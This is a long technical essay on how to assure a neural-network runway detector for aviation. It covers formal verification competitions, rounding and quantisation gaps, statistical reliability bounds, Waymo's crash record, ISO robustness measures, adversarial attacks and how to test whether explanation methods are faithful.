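| Simplified YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

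Network size does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled all 18 instances for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed to settle 75 of the 200 for the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000. This is partly due to the choice of property, since some of the VGG-16 instances change only a single pixel. The proposers also removed the transformer and CIFAR-100 instances that a simple method could already prove, so the tool would probably settle a larger share of ordinary test images.

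The object detector is the network in the table most similar to the runway network, since both locate something in an image. Its images are 52 pixels square, about one-hundredth the size of the runway images, and its property only requires that at least one predicted box still identifies the right object. Only the Collins Aerospace set has larger inputs than the runway network, and the tools found counterexamples for all six of its properties. So the tools need to improve before anyone can routinely prove that every corner stays within two pixels in a full-sized image.

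*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances in the main track. The smallest network has about 100 parameters and the largest again has 138 million. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A new format for writing properties lets people state requirements involving several networks, such as that two networks behave alike.

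### When the verifier is wrong

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. A report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Because wrong answers are dangerous, the competition deducts 150 points for each one and awards 10 for each correct answer.

For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample placed where the usual search methods tend to miss it. Any tool that reports a proof on one of these problems is therefore wrong. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, reported 12 proofs, and CORA, which finished fourth, reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because its own team designed the problems.

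Neither NeuralSAT nor CORA lost points for these errors under the main scoring rule. That rule accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property with no numerical tolerance when the organisers ran it on their own machines. Some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, so Kaulen and colleagues also scored the contest with a tolerance of one millionth. With that tolerance, CORA's score on this set fell from 180 points to −2,700.

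On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, the strict rule gave α,β-CROWN credit for 29 counterexamples and another tool, NNV, credit for 190 proofs, so these two tools must also have earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 problems. NNV has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain why it reported so many proofs.

Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance that loosens the limits in a property changes what must be proved, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the looser version. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to obey the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output missed by less than 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. This is sensible for a contest, but a certifier couldn't leave such a case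 unresolved.

It would be better for the verifier to write out its proof, so that a separate and much simpler program could check every step. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, a certifier who accepts the result also has to trust the tool, its settings and the hardware it ran on.

### The network on paper and the network on board

ISO/IEC's standard divides the use of formal methods into three steps. First, engineers build a mathematical model that "precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system". Then they write the requirement mathematically. Finally, a tool checks the model against the requirement and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

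For the second step, the standard requires engineers to describe the domain, the set of inputs in question, by clearly defined attributes. A stability criterion must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. It must also apply to the whole domain, so a good score on a validation set isn't enough. Anyone who uses such a criterion to compare two networks must give them the same task, domain and objective. Under these rules, a company couldn't report that its network is "97% verified" without saying over which inputs. The rules don't specify how large δ should be. For a runway camera, that depends on the conditions the camera will meet in service.

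Proofs about neural networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders, so a counterexample can work on one machine and not on another. A proof can fail for the same reason. If the smallest possible output is exactly on the limit in the mathematical model, rounding may push it past the limit when the network runs on an aircraft.

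Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a slightly tighter limit than they need. If rounding never moves a corner by more than a hundredth of a pixel, a proof for 1.99 pixels covers the two-pixel requirement. Some tools, such as PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, can also include rounding in their bounds, but those bounds have to match the arithmetic of the onboard computer.

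Quantisation, the rounding of weights to a coarse scale, causes a larger gap. Engineers often use it to fit a network onto a small computer. Suppose the earlier example subtracted 1.3 times each ReLU instead of 1 times, and the requirement was that *y* stays above 0.2. The smallest value of *y* is 1 − 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.22, so the proof succeeds. If the aircraft's chip stores weights only in steps of 0.5, then 1.3 becomes 1.5, the smallest value drops to 0.1, and the requirement fails. Real chips use finer steps, but they round every weight, and the errors can add up.

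The obvious remedy is to verify the quantised network itself. VNN-COMP includes road-sign networks in which most or all weights are 1 or −1, the most extreme rounding possible. The best of them recognises 96% of German road signs correctly. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 43 of the 45 problems in this set, each time by finding a counterexample. The tools can therefore analyse at least some quantised networks, and high accuracy on test images doesn't mean that a network is locally robust.

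### Why proofs about code don't carry over

Proofs about ordinary software now take much less work. Anthropic (October 2026) reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such work used to take experts years. For example, the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

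One can trust these proofs without trusting the AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The same kind of checking has supported much larger results, such as CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness (*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026).

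AI may not be able to do the same for neural networks, because the properties to be proved are very different. "This program never reads memory it doesn't own" means the same thing for a video player and a database, and it can be stated without defining a video. An engineer could also prove it for the code that runs the runway network, but the proof would be just as valid if every weight in the network were random, so it would not show whether the network puts the corners in the right place.

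Code also has a structure that a proof can follow. If a routine sorts a list by going through it repeatedly, a prover can state what is true after each pass (say, that the last few items are in their final order) and show that the next pass keeps it true. That one argument covers lists of any length. Nobody can say what a particular weight in a neural network is for, so there are no natural intermediate claims to prove, and the tools rely on bounds and case-splitting instead.

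AI can speed this up, as Vibecheck's second place suggests, and might invent better methods. But it cannot supply the missing definition of a runway in a form that people could check. If another network provided the definition, someone would have to assure that network too.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something more ambitious, extending proof from the network to its effects on the world. The proposed system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

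VNN-COMP already includes a small example of a similar idea, in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. No one can define "every image of a taxiway", so researchers attached a second network that generates the images. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, and a property can cover whole ranges of positions and headings. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other.

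The image generator is a rudimentary world model, and the proofs hold only for images it can generate. If it can't generate a puddle that reflects the sky, the proofs don't apply when a real scene contains one.

Critics see this as a fundamental problem. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern symbols, and that they can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation of the physical world. Only observation can show whether the approximation is good enough. Nor can anyone prove that a safety specification lists every unacceptable effect. Even when proof completes the verification of a system, the system still has to be validated.

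Defenders of the proposal accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but reply that the model needn't be complete or exact. It can allow for uncertainty by including a range of possible outcomes, and the proof then covers the whole range. The specification needn't capture everything people value either, since for a limited task it may be enough to rule out particular harms. Because the model and the specification are explicit, experts can criticise and test them piece by piece, which they can't do with a network's weights. The system can also check observations against the model and switch to a safer mode if any contradict it.

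This reply seems convincing where the relevant physics is simple and well measured, as with the motion of an aircraft that is taxiing slowly. It is weaker for camera images. To be safe, the model would have to include even glare that hides the centre line completely, but then no camera-based controller could pass. If the designers exclude the worst glare, the proof may succeed, but its value depends on how often that glare occurs and whether the aircraft detects it in time, which someone has to find out at real airports.

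## What can testing show about reliability and robustness?

Flight tests at real airports show how the runway network performs on real images, which no proof can do because a proof relies on a model of the world. Testers can count the network's errors and estimate how often it will go wrong in service. Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes more tests, and the rate required of the most critical equipment would take far more than anyone can fly.

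### What a run without failures is worth

Suppose the runway network guides 300 test approaches and never misplaces a corner badly enough to count as a failure. It may be perfect, or it may fail once in a thousand approaches and have been lucky. To find out which failure rates the tests make implausible, let *p* be the probability of failure on one approach. If the approaches are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

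(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 300 clean approaches therefore put the failure rate below about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean approaches. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 approaches.

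The 95% describes the test, not the network. A network that fails more often than the bound would pass it less than 5% of the time. If a company tests 20 networks that each have a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. An assessor who sees only the successful run would be badly misled, so the number of other runs matters.

### One failure in a billion hours

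In civil aviation, the best-known reliability requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less strict than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

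Demonstrating this rate under the zero-failure bound takes 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years. Even if the acceptable failure rate were a hundred times higher, a single aircraft would need more than 3,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a slightly different calculation. They used a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

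They also worked out what this means for each input. If *K* inputs arrive per hour and each has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Ktp*)

At ten inputs per second, a ten-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, so *p* has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so they could plot how the failure rate falls with each fix and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first,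 and the ones that remain rarely do. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 such hours, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of surviving a million more is about 0.1%. To be more confident, the observer needs other evidence, such as earlier successes with the same development method. After *n* successes in *n* projects, similar reasoning gives the next project a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so even ten successful projects leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh system isn't reliable enough.

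Using several networks can make a system more reliable, but testing each network separately does not show by how much. Testers can easily demonstrate that a network fails on one image in 1,000. If three such networks fail independently, all three will fail together on one image in a billion. But some images are harder than others. Suppose 1% of images are hard, and each network fails on a tenth of those, independently of the others, and on none of the rest. Each network still fails on one image in 1,000, but all three now fail together on one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently.

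Cheap computing has weakened one part of the 1993 argument. A million simulated aircraft running in parallel would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. The resulting bound would hold for the simulator's images, but for real camera images only if the simulator produced the rare scenes that cause failures about as often as they occur in reality. Checking this for very rare scenes would again take an enormous number of real flights.

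Testing works well for more modest claims, since 3,000 approaches without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Aviation partly avoids the problem because the one-in-a-billion requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults, and developers meet DO-178C's objectives instead. It is then a matter of judgement how far good development practice justifies belief in a very low failure rate. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming accidents are sufficiently improbable often turn out to be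 wrong.

### The record of a driverless fleet

Driverless taxis are now among the few learned systems that have been in service long enough to test this reasoning. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

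This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a fatality rate like the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. A test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars match the human fatality rate. RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. The company says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatalities.

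Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to support a claim about injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. This works out at about 180 crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected at the human rate, a difference much too large to be due to chance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the count works out at about 3, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

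Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the US regulator, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. There is also some independent support. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles.

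These results apply to the kinds of roads where Waymo drove most of its miles. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three cars had entered an active construction closure, and in a separate incident a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries occurred, so these events would not appear in a count of injury crashes. A fleet with a very good crash record can therefore still repeatedly fail to recognise a particular hazard.

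### What follows when the software changes

Waymo's total covers many software releases. An earlier version of its data page listed 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, argues that the constant changes to software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo argues that researchers routinely pool versions when they study safety technology, that recent miles already make up a larger share, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Waymo evaluates each new release separately before deployment and presents the evidence in a safety case, a form of assurance case.

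The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's releases as a group have caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have, but it is weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Suppose that release has driven 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The zero-failure bound is then 0.3 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.21, so the release's own record can't yet show that it causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers. That record could show an advantage for injuries in general, because human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes over the same distance.

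To rely also on the miles driven before the update, one needs an argument that the update made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to the harm a bad fix could do, and they write that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix. Fixes can also fail to work. Waymo had taken corrective action after similar construction-zone incidents in May 2026, but according to the California regulator its cars kept entering active zones.

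This is less of a problem in aviation as long as developers freeze the weights before approval. But if Daedalean's engineers retrained the runway network to handle one difficult runway, every weight could change, including those that matter for the other runways. It would then be hard to argue that the old test flights still count fully as evidence for the retrained network.

### When the tests don't match the service

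The 3/*n* bound depends on three assumptions: the tests are representative of service, they are independent, and neither the system nor its use changes afterwards. Strigini, who agrees with RAND's conclusion, makes the last assumption explicit for RAND's calculation in a comment quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025).

Consecutive camera images may not be independent tests, because they are almost identical, with the same runway, sun and dirt on the lens. Suppose the runway network processes ten images per second during 100 three-minute approaches and fails on none of the 180,000 images. If the conditions during each approach decide whether the network fails, the testers have run only 100 independent tests and can conclude only that fewer than 3% of approaches will have a failure. In that case, it would be wrong to count every image as a separate test and put the failure rate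 below one in 60,000 images.

Whether the tests are representative depends on which conditions appear and how often each one occurs. The following example uses the same network in testing and in service.

| Position of the sun | Failures per 10,000 approaches | Share of test approaches | Share of approaches in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 99% | 70% |
| Low and straight ahead | 100 | 1% | 30% |
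| Overall failures per 10,000 approaches | | about 2 | about 31 |

The failure rate is 15 times higher in service, even though the weights are unchanged and the tests included low sun. An operator with a west-facing runway and a busy evening schedule could easily produce such a shift.

Testers can report each condition separately and combine the results using the mix expected in service. Doing so shows how weak the evidence is for some conditions. If 3,000 approaches with the test mix produce no failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is one in 1,000. But if only 30 of those approaches had a low sun, the network could still fail on up to 10% of low-sun approaches, which would mean failures on about 3% of all approaches with the service mix. Testers would do better to fly many more low-sun approaches than the natural share. They also have to know in advance that the sun's position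 matters, because they can't reweight results by a condition that nobody recorded.

Waymo has the same problem, because its injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Moving cars between cities would change the fleet's average without any change to the software. The human rates vary even more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo weights the human benchmark by where its cars drive. It can't do the same for time of day, because human mileage data are only available as annual averages.

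### Five ways to measure robustness

Ordinary flights contain few difficult images, so testers also create difficult conditions. ISO/IEC 24029-3, which ISO (2025) circulated as a draft for comment, covers statistical methods for doing this and complements the standard on formal proof. The draft keeps the AI vocabulary's "any circumstances" definition of robustness, but in practice it requires an organisation to describe the intended domain and specify which disturbances the network should withstand.

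The draft describes five kinds of measure. The figures in the table are invented for the runway network.

| Measure | Possible result | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | 98% of corners are within ten pixels in clear air and 91% in haze, a drop of seven points | Compare with a threshold |
| Failure rate under a set perturbation | Darkening 1,000 images moves a corner too far in 12 of them, or 1.2% | Compare with a threshold |
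| Estimated minimal perturbation | It takes a change of at least three brightness steps to move a corner too far | Compare networks |
| Rare-event simulation | A random change of limited size moves a corner too far with a probability of one in 10 million | Compare with a threshold |
| Curvature | One network's outputs bend less sharply than another's as the input varies | Compare networks |

Performance drop is the easiest to understand, but it only measures consistency, so it means little without the accuracy itself.

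Testers can sometimes measure the failure rate under a specified perturbation without labelled images, by comparing the network's outputs before and after the change. This makes the test easy to run on a large scale, but the comparison can't show whether the original output was right. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances, since a network that works in haze and in low sun separately may still fail when they occur together.

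Estimated minimal perturbation depends on how steeply the output can change as the input changes. Suppose a network that sorts images into two classes gives the correct one a lead of 6 points, and testers estimate that changing every pixel by one brightness step can reduce the lead by at most 2 points. Reversing the decision would then take a change of at least 3 steps. But the testers estimate the steepness from samples, and if they miss a place where one step reduces the lead by 6 points, a single step may be enough. A proof would have to bound the steepness everywhere. The draft recommends using this measure to compare networks, not to assess one network in absolute terms.

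Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a very small probability of failure. If one random change in a billion breaks a requirement, plain sampling would need billions of runs to find it. Multi-level splitting, one form of rare-event simulation, works in stages. Testers find changes that move a corner slightly, create variations of them, keep the variations that move it further, and repeat. If one in ten passes each of nine stages, the overall probability is one in a billion, and a few thousand runs per stage may be enough to estimate it.

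This figure is the probability that a random change to a particular image, of a kind and size that the testers chose, breaks the requirement. It can't be converted into failures per flight hour, which is the figure aviation wants, because real scenes don't differ from each other by random noise. The method can also miss an isolated failure that no gradual path leads to. According to the draft, such methods aren't sound, though they can search widely and produce counterexamples.

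Under the same heading, the draft includes measures of the network's uncertainty. One involves running the same image through the network several times with random parts switched off, and treating small differences between the outputs as a sign of robustness. This seems questionable for a landing aid, because a network that picks the taxiway instead of the runway with complete confidence every time would score very well.

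Curvature analysis assumes that realistic inputs form a fairly simple shape within the space of all possible inputs. Images of one runway, for instance, vary mainly with the aircraft's position and heading and the light. If this is true, a robust network's outputs should also form a simple shape, without sharp bends. The draft again recommends using the result only to compare networks.

For the other three measures, the organisation must set and justify a threshold before the assessment. The draft gives no numbers for these thresholds. In the example, the seven-point drop in haze would pass with a ten-point threshold but fail with a five-point one. The organisation can also wait until development to set a threshold, after measuring baseline performance, which makes it tempting to choose one that the network already meets. A threshold is more convincing if it is based on what the rest of the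 aircraft can tolerate, such as the largest corner error that still keeps the guidance within safe limits.

The draft also requires regular checks in operation, with fresh data and the same thresholds. The organisation may then notice when the mix of conditions has changed from the one it tested, but only if the fresh data are representative.

### Scores against an attacker

Adversarial robustness is harder to score, because the disturbance comes from someone trying to cause a failure. The draft measures it as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when an attack may change each input by up to a fixed amount. Testers run a program that searches for a change to each image, within that limit, that causes a misclassification. If it finds one for 20 images out of 100, the network is vulnerable on at least those 20. The other 80 may be safe, or the search may have missed such a change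 for some of them.

A defence can therefore improve the score by removing harmful changes or merely by making them harder for the usual search programs to find. Published defences have often done only the latter. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 defences they examined by designing attacks for each one, although the original researchers had tried to test against such attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 12 defences for language models. Most of these were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

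These tests assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of time and computing power. That assumption is more plausible for aircraft equipment, which stays in service for decades and which an attacker could buy and study. It may be unrealistic for a product that changes every month. The ISO draft names several attack methods that testers can use, but its clause on adversarial robustness doesn't require them to design an attack for the specific defence they are testing. Two companies could therefore report very different scores for the same network.

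More test flights wouldn't resolve this, because the 3/*n* bound assumes that inputs in service come from the same source as the tests, and an attacker chooses images deliberately. Even if only one possible image in a billion fools the network, an attacker who can find that image and project it onto a runway may make the network fail on every approach.

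## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Tests can show how often the runway network misplaces a corner, but not why. An engineer needs the reason to fix the fault, and an accident investigator needs it to prevent another accident. Software tools now generate explanations, often as a coloured map over the camera image to show which parts influenced the output. Some of these maps are wrong but can look as convincing as correct ones.

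Researchers try to measure both the faithfulness of an explanation, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the output, and its usefulness, which is how much it helps the person who receives it. A full printout of a neural network's arithmetic is perfectly faithful, but it would not help a pilot.

### Models that people can read

Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful to the model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), gives two examples: a small decision tree, and a linear model with fewer than ten variables that each have a clear meaning. Suppose a linear model predicts an aircraft's landing distance in metres as 200, plus 8 for each knot of approach speed, plus 100 if the runway is wet. At 70 knots on a wet runway,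 the prediction is 860 metres. Anyone can check this on paper and see that the prediction would be 100 metres shorter on a dry runway.

A neural network also has a complete explanation of this kind, namely its millions of multiplications and additions, but nobody can follow them all. Engineers therefore add a second, simpler account of what the network did. A popular tool called LIME fits a linear model that imitates the network near one input. For an image, it divides the picture into patches, greys out random combinations of them, records how the network's output changes, and gives each patch a weight. It looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

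*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the network, *L* measures how far *g* departs from it, π defines which inputs count as nearby, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. Using more patches would imitate the network better but make the result harder to read. An explanation of this kind is an approximation by design, so someone has to check how close it is.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. One of her group's methods produces classifiers made of a manageable number of if-then rules. Cima and colleagues don't pursue this option because they assume that simple models couldn't perform well enough on their tasks. That seems right for camera images, since a rule about a single colour value would mean nothing to a reader. Researchers disagree about whether readable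 models are less accurate in other applications.

### What engineers and pilots need

EASA's concept paper has 19 objectives for explainability, divided between its two kinds. For the kind meant for engineers, certifiers and investigators, a company should list who needs explanations and why, then choose methods that meet those needs. The methods should at least help to link inputs to outputs, detect remaining bias, and check for unintended behaviour. The company must also record enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs from before an accident. EASA expects this kind of explainability at every level of automation.

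The explanations an operator needs depend on their role. EASA sees no need for new explanations when a system only improves what a pilot already sees, as an enhanced traffic display does. If a system recommends a diversion airport, the pilot needs to know the reasons in order to decide. A fully autonomous aircraft has no operator who needs explanations, but investigators would still need them after a crash.

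EASA's five attributes for operators are understandability, relevance, level of detail, timeliness and validity, which closely follow its definition. It gives fairly concrete advice on the first four. For example, an explanation is relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. If a system can lower the undercarriage by itself, it should inform the crew beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft performs. For validity, however, EASA gives only a one-sentence objective that the company should ensure it, and suggests no way of doing so. In a paper prepared for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for a level of explanation that fits "the safety and operational context", which again concerns whether an explanation is suitable more than whether it is true.

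A good explanation should lower the pilot's trust when the system is wrong, so the quality of an explanation shouldn't be measured by how much it increases trust. EASA points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't do so.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes approaches for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including industry, policymakers and end users, and gives guidance on applying them over a system's life cycle. It helps a company choose a method, but the company still has to check whether the explanations are true.

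### Dividing the credit between features

Many added explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a score for its influence on the output. A feature might be a pixel, a patch of an image, or a number such as airspeed. The score depends on how the method defines influence, as two small functions show.

AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The input to explain is (1,1), and the baseline, which represents both features being absent, is (0,0).

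The leave-one-out method resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by starting with every feature at its baseline, switching the features on one at a time, and averaging each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. For AND, the second feature switched on raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, while for OR the first one does. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both cases.

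| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one feature | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Suppose the features are a runway's painted edge lines and its threshold markings, and an output of 1 means that the network has found the runway. If the network computes AND, it misses the runway when the paint on either feature is worn, whereas if it computes OR, it can still find the runway from the other feature. A safety engineer would want to know which function the network computes, but the Shapley values are the same for both.

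Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, but its scores can mislead. For OR, both features score 0, although the network would detect nothing if both were missing. For AND, the scores add up to 2 even though the output rose by only 1, so they can't be read as shares of the increase. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, which is part of their appeal.

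Listing the outputs for every combination of features would fully show how the features affect the output, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Two features require four evaluations, and 20 image patches require more than a million. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, therefore evaluates only a sample of the combinations.

The choice of baseline can also hide a cause. Integrated Gradients, another common method, averages how steeply the output responds to each pixel along a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, then multiplies this average by the pixel's total change. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel doesn't change and scores zero. Dark tyre marks that caused the runway network's error would therefore score close to zero.

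### Testing faithfulness

In the oldest kind of test, an engineer deletes features and measures how the output changes. Cima and colleagues illustrate this with a network that detects aircraft. They slide a plain rectangle across a picture of a helicopter and record how much the network's confidence drops at each position. To test an existing attribution, an engineer can blank out pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall faster than it would if the engineer blanked out pixels at random.

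When pixels are blanked out to test an explanation, the model's output may fall because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, and not because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They removed the supposedly important pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. With a random 90% of the pixels removed, a network trained on ImageNet photographs still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on complete images. Removing the pixels chosen by several popular explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones.

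That result reflected poorly on those methods, but the test has its own flaws. The new network isn't the one the attribution was computed for, and it may learn to use clues that the original ignored. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the answer, since removing a helicopter exactly leaves a helicopter-shaped hole. And if a network computes something like OR, deleting one of two redundant features changes nothing, so the test would penalise an attribution that correctly identified that feature.

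In 2018, in work summarised by Cima and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues instead tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They compared a trained network's maps with those of a network with random weights, and with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise its training images. If the maps barely change, they can't reveal much about what the network learned. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed, but a popular method called guided backpropagation failed. Its maps look sharp partly because they behave much like an edge detector, which outlines objects in any picture without training.

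The randomisation test takes little compute, and failing it is a good reason to reject a method. Passing it is only weak evidence that the method is sound, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "husky" and "flute" look much alike on the same photograph of a dog. Such a map may show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

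Another approach is to check whether different methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues did this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Their measures included the proportion of top-ranked features that two methods have in common and whether the methods give those features the same signs. If three of the top five features match, the overlap is 60%. They found that leading methods often disagree, and that practitioners tend to resolve the disagreement with ad hoc rules, such as choosing a favourite method. A company could exploit this by showing an auditor only the most flattering explanation.

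Agreement between explanation methods doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. If we extend AND to the smooth function *xy* and OR to *x* + *y* − *xy*, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each input for both functions, as Shapley values do. The methods agree, but neither shows whether the network has a backup.

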